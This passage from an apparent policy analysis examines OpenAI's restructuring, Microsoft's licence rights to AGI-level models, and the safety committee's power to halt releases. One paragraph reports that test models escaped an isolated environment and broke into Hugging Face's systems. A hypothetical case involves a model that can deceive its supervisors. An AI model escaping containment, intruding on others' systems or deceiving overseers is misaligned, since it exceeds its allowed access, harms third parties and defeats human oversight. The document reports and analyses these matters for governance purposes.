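OpenAI could instead use the model only for its own research. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have had research rights to it until the end of 2030 at the latest, but OpenAI had no known duty to hand over a copy. It is now unclear whether Microsoft has any rights to OpenAI's internal models. Under either agreement, OpenAI would probably be the only company running the model.

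OpenAI has already had a system that it considered too dangerous to release without new protections. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had assessed Astra, then unreleased, as having "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing, added safeguards and said it planned to release the model soon. Astra models are now public.

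Altman also said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. He has used the term loosely before, so his statement is weak evidence that such a system would meet the contract's definition. It is better evidence that OpenAI expects its internal models to remain more capable than the ones it sells.

The safety committee's power over an internal model is uncertain. California's memorandum gives the committee authority to halt "the release of models or AI systems", and using a model inside the company is not ordinarily a release. But the committee also oversees safety practices for "model development and deployment", and OpenAI would arguably be deploying a model if it put thousands of copies to work on research. The committee's approval right might also cover such use, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without reading the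 contract.

Legal penalties may also be weaker for internal models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, applies to models OpenAI uses internally. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. This second framework mostly covers models OpenAI deploys externally, and it is the one OpenAI could face penalties for breaking.

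OpenAI's safety committee cannot stop a dangerous use of a model if it doesn't know about it, and even OpenAI's managers may not know what an unreleased model is doing. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. It has said that the safety committee will oversee its investigation, but it has not said whether the committee knew about earlier escapes.

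The Foundation may have a better claim to an internal AGI than Microsoft does. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation free access to the research, models and staff that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could demand that outside experts working for the Foundation test the model. However, access might not include a copy of the weights, because any arrangement has to preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property.

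### The safety committee halts a release that Microsoft wants

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI plans to launch a post-AGI model in June, and Microsoft wants to use it in Copilot. In May, the safety committee halts the release because tests show that the model can deceive the people supervising it.

If Microsoft does not yet have the weights, the committee can require OpenAI Group to withhold them as a safety measure. Microsoft might sue for breach of its licence, and a court might award it damages. But OpenAI Group's directors could not release the weights to avoid those damages, because they are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety issues.

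If Microsoft already has the weights, perhaps because its engineers needed them to prepare Copilot for the launch, the committee's position is much weaker. The committee has authority over OpenAI, but there is no sign that Microsoft agreed to obey it. OpenAI would have to argue that the licence does not yet cover the model.

Under the October terms, OpenAI could have argued that the halt was an appropriate safety guardrail, although Microsoft might have replied that guardrails applied only to post-AGI models and that the panel had not verified AGI. OpenAI could also have argued that the model was now only for research, but Microsoft would then still have had research rights to it for a time. It is unclear whether OpenAI could make either argument under the current terms, because the companies have not said whether the guardrails and the research rights survived the April amendment.

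The licence probably specifies when Microsoft's rights to a new model begin, and this may be the most important unpublished detail for judging whether OpenAI's safety committee can keep a dangerous AGI off the market. If the rights begin when OpenAI finishes training a model, Microsoft could use one that the committee had stopped OpenAI from selling. The committee's decision would in practice bind Microsoft too if the rights begin only when OpenAI first sells the model.

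Microsoft could also put pressure on the people making the decision. It could join other shareholders in voting out directors of OpenAI Group, but it could not remove Kolter, because shareholders have no vote on the Foundation's board. OpenAI also depends on Azure for much of its computing. In November 2023, employees and Microsoft forced OpenAI's board to reverse Altman's firing within a week, even though the directors had full legal authority to fire him. A safety halt would be easier to defend than the firing, because the committee could point to test results and to promises that two attorneys general can enforce.

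Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft had exclusive rights and would have had fewer allies in this dispute. Now Amazon might also be waiting to sell the model, so the committee could face pressure from several large partners at once.

### Microsoft builds its own AGI from OpenAI's technology

Nadella has said that Microsoft already improves its own models by distilling from OpenAI's. Suleyman expected Microsoft to need several years to reach the frontier, so it is unlikely to build AGI soon. But it has good reason to try, because around 70 percent of its AI revenue depended on OpenAI, according to an August 2026 report by Corden.

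If Microsoft built its own AGI, it would hold all five powers over it. Microsoft's board, which its shareholders elect, would decide whether to release the system. OpenAI's safety committee would have no authority over it, and neither OpenAI nor its Foundation has any known right to a share of the profits. The conditions set by the two attorneys general would not apply, because those conditions bind only OpenAI.

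Under the October terms, models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's IP were subject to compute thresholds until OpenAI declared AGI. It is unclear whether a distilled model "uses OpenAI's IP", because it is trained on another model's outputs and contains none of that model's weights or code. But Microsoft's right to train on OpenAI's outputs presumably came from its licence, so OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the thresholds applied.

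Under the October terms, Microsoft's exclusive rights and revenue share would end early only if OpenAI declared AGI and the panel agreed. If Microsoft had reached AGI first, it could therefore have owned an AGI while still collecting a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. The announcement did not specify whose AGI counted, so OpenAI might have tried to declare AGI based on Microsoft's system, but the companies probably meant OpenAI's own.

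If the thresholds survived the April amendment, an AGI declaration by OpenAI would free Microsoft from them, which may be the only reason Microsoft still has to want one. If the companies dropped the thresholds, Microsoft can train models of any size with whatever OpenAI technology its licence still covers. The companies also have not said whether Microsoft could keep using a model distilled from one of OpenAI's after the licence ends in 2032.

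OpenAI might even have to help Microsoft build AGI. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that is about to reach AGI first, and to help it. The attorneys general had OpenAI Group adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. But Not For Private Gain points out that the commitment is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, so it is not legally binding. OpenAI could also deny that Microsoft's project was value-aligned.

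### Whether the public lost anything

Critics of the changes argue that OpenAI's nonprofit had kept AGI for itself to govern on humanity's behalf, and that OpenAI then gave a commercial company access to it. Not For Private Gain makes this argument most clearly. It says that under the old structure, OpenAI could have decided not to commercialize AGI if that best served humanity, and "that is no longer the case".

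This argument is strongest for an AGI that is safe but might let the few companies with access to it take over much of the economy. Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit could have refused to license such a system to Microsoft for that reason and offered it to hospitals, universities and governments instead. Now Microsoft would probably have a right to any AGI that OpenAI released. The safety committee could object only if "safety and security" included that kind of economic harm.

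OpenAI lost the right to release an AGI to others while excluding Microsoft, but the coalition overstates the loss when it suggests that OpenAI can no longer decide against commercializing AGI. No known term of either agreement requires OpenAI to release a model, and the directors the Foundation appoints could still keep an AGI off the market if they were willing to give up the revenue.

A second group of critics would say the nonprofit never had much control to lose. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He was talking about its control in general, but the same argument applies to the AGI clause. The board would have had to use the clause against Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing,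 while OpenAI's employees held shares whose value depended on commercial success. If the board could never realistically have done that, OpenAI gave up little when it agreed to remove the clause. The Foundation also got written powers over safety during the same restructuring.

This argument is convincing about 2023 but less so about later years. OpenAI now buys computing from several companies and has raised money from many investors, so it depends less on Microsoft. A board in 2029 might have been able to use the clause. Microsoft's lawyers evidently thought a court might enforce it, or the company would have had little reason to negotiate for rights to post-AGI models. Kolter's testimony is at least some evidence that the nonprofit now imposes its values on the business.

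One could also argue that Microsoft's access benefits the public. No prominent person seems to have argued this about the 2025 and 2026 changes, but it follows from the OpenAI founders' fear in 2017 that one person or company would control AGI. If only OpenAI could run the system, about a dozen people would decide who could use it and at what price. A second company with the weights could keep serving customers if OpenAI collapsed or cut them off. Its engineers could also test the model themselves and contradict OpenAI if it lied about what the model could do.

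Microsoft is poorly placed to play this role. It owns a quarter of OpenAI and, as Bishop reported, made $10 billion from it in three months, so exposing OpenAI's failings would cost it a great deal. It would probably also have no copy of an internal model, the kind that would give OpenAI the most power over everyone else. A second copy would also make a dangerous system harder to stop, because both companies would have to agree to switch it off.

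### The facts behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly Microsoft could have built AGI without access to OpenAI's. If it would have taken six months, the original clause protected the public only briefly, and OpenAI gave up little by removing it. But the nonprofit gave up a long period in which it could have decided how to introduce AGI if Microsoft would have needed five years. Suleyman's estimate that Microsoft needed several years just to reach the frontier favours the longer figure, and he made it while Microsoft still had OpenAI's technology to learn from.

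The effect of sharing or withholding OpenAI's system also depends on its competitors. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, told O'Brien in June 2026 that OpenAI appeared to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. If either reached AGI within months of OpenAI, withholding OpenAI's system from Microsoft would do little to keep AGI from commercial companies. Giving Microsoft a copy would also do little to limit OpenAI's power, because rivals would already be limiting it.

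Whether Microsoft's access is a check on OpenAI depends on whether Microsoft can run a new model without OpenAI's permission. If it can, Microsoft is a real alternative to OpenAI, but it could also ignore OpenAI's safety committee. If it can't, the committee's decisions are more secure, but OpenAI has more power over who gets to use AGI. The same unpublished terms determine Microsoft's independence and the committee's power over it, so it is inconsistent to assume both that Microsoft is independent enough to restrain OpenAI and that the committee can restrain Microsoft.

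The last open question is how the Foundation's directors would act if the mission conflicted with financial interests. The committee's two formal delays are the best evidence so far, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models they affected, how long they lasted or what the committee was worried about.
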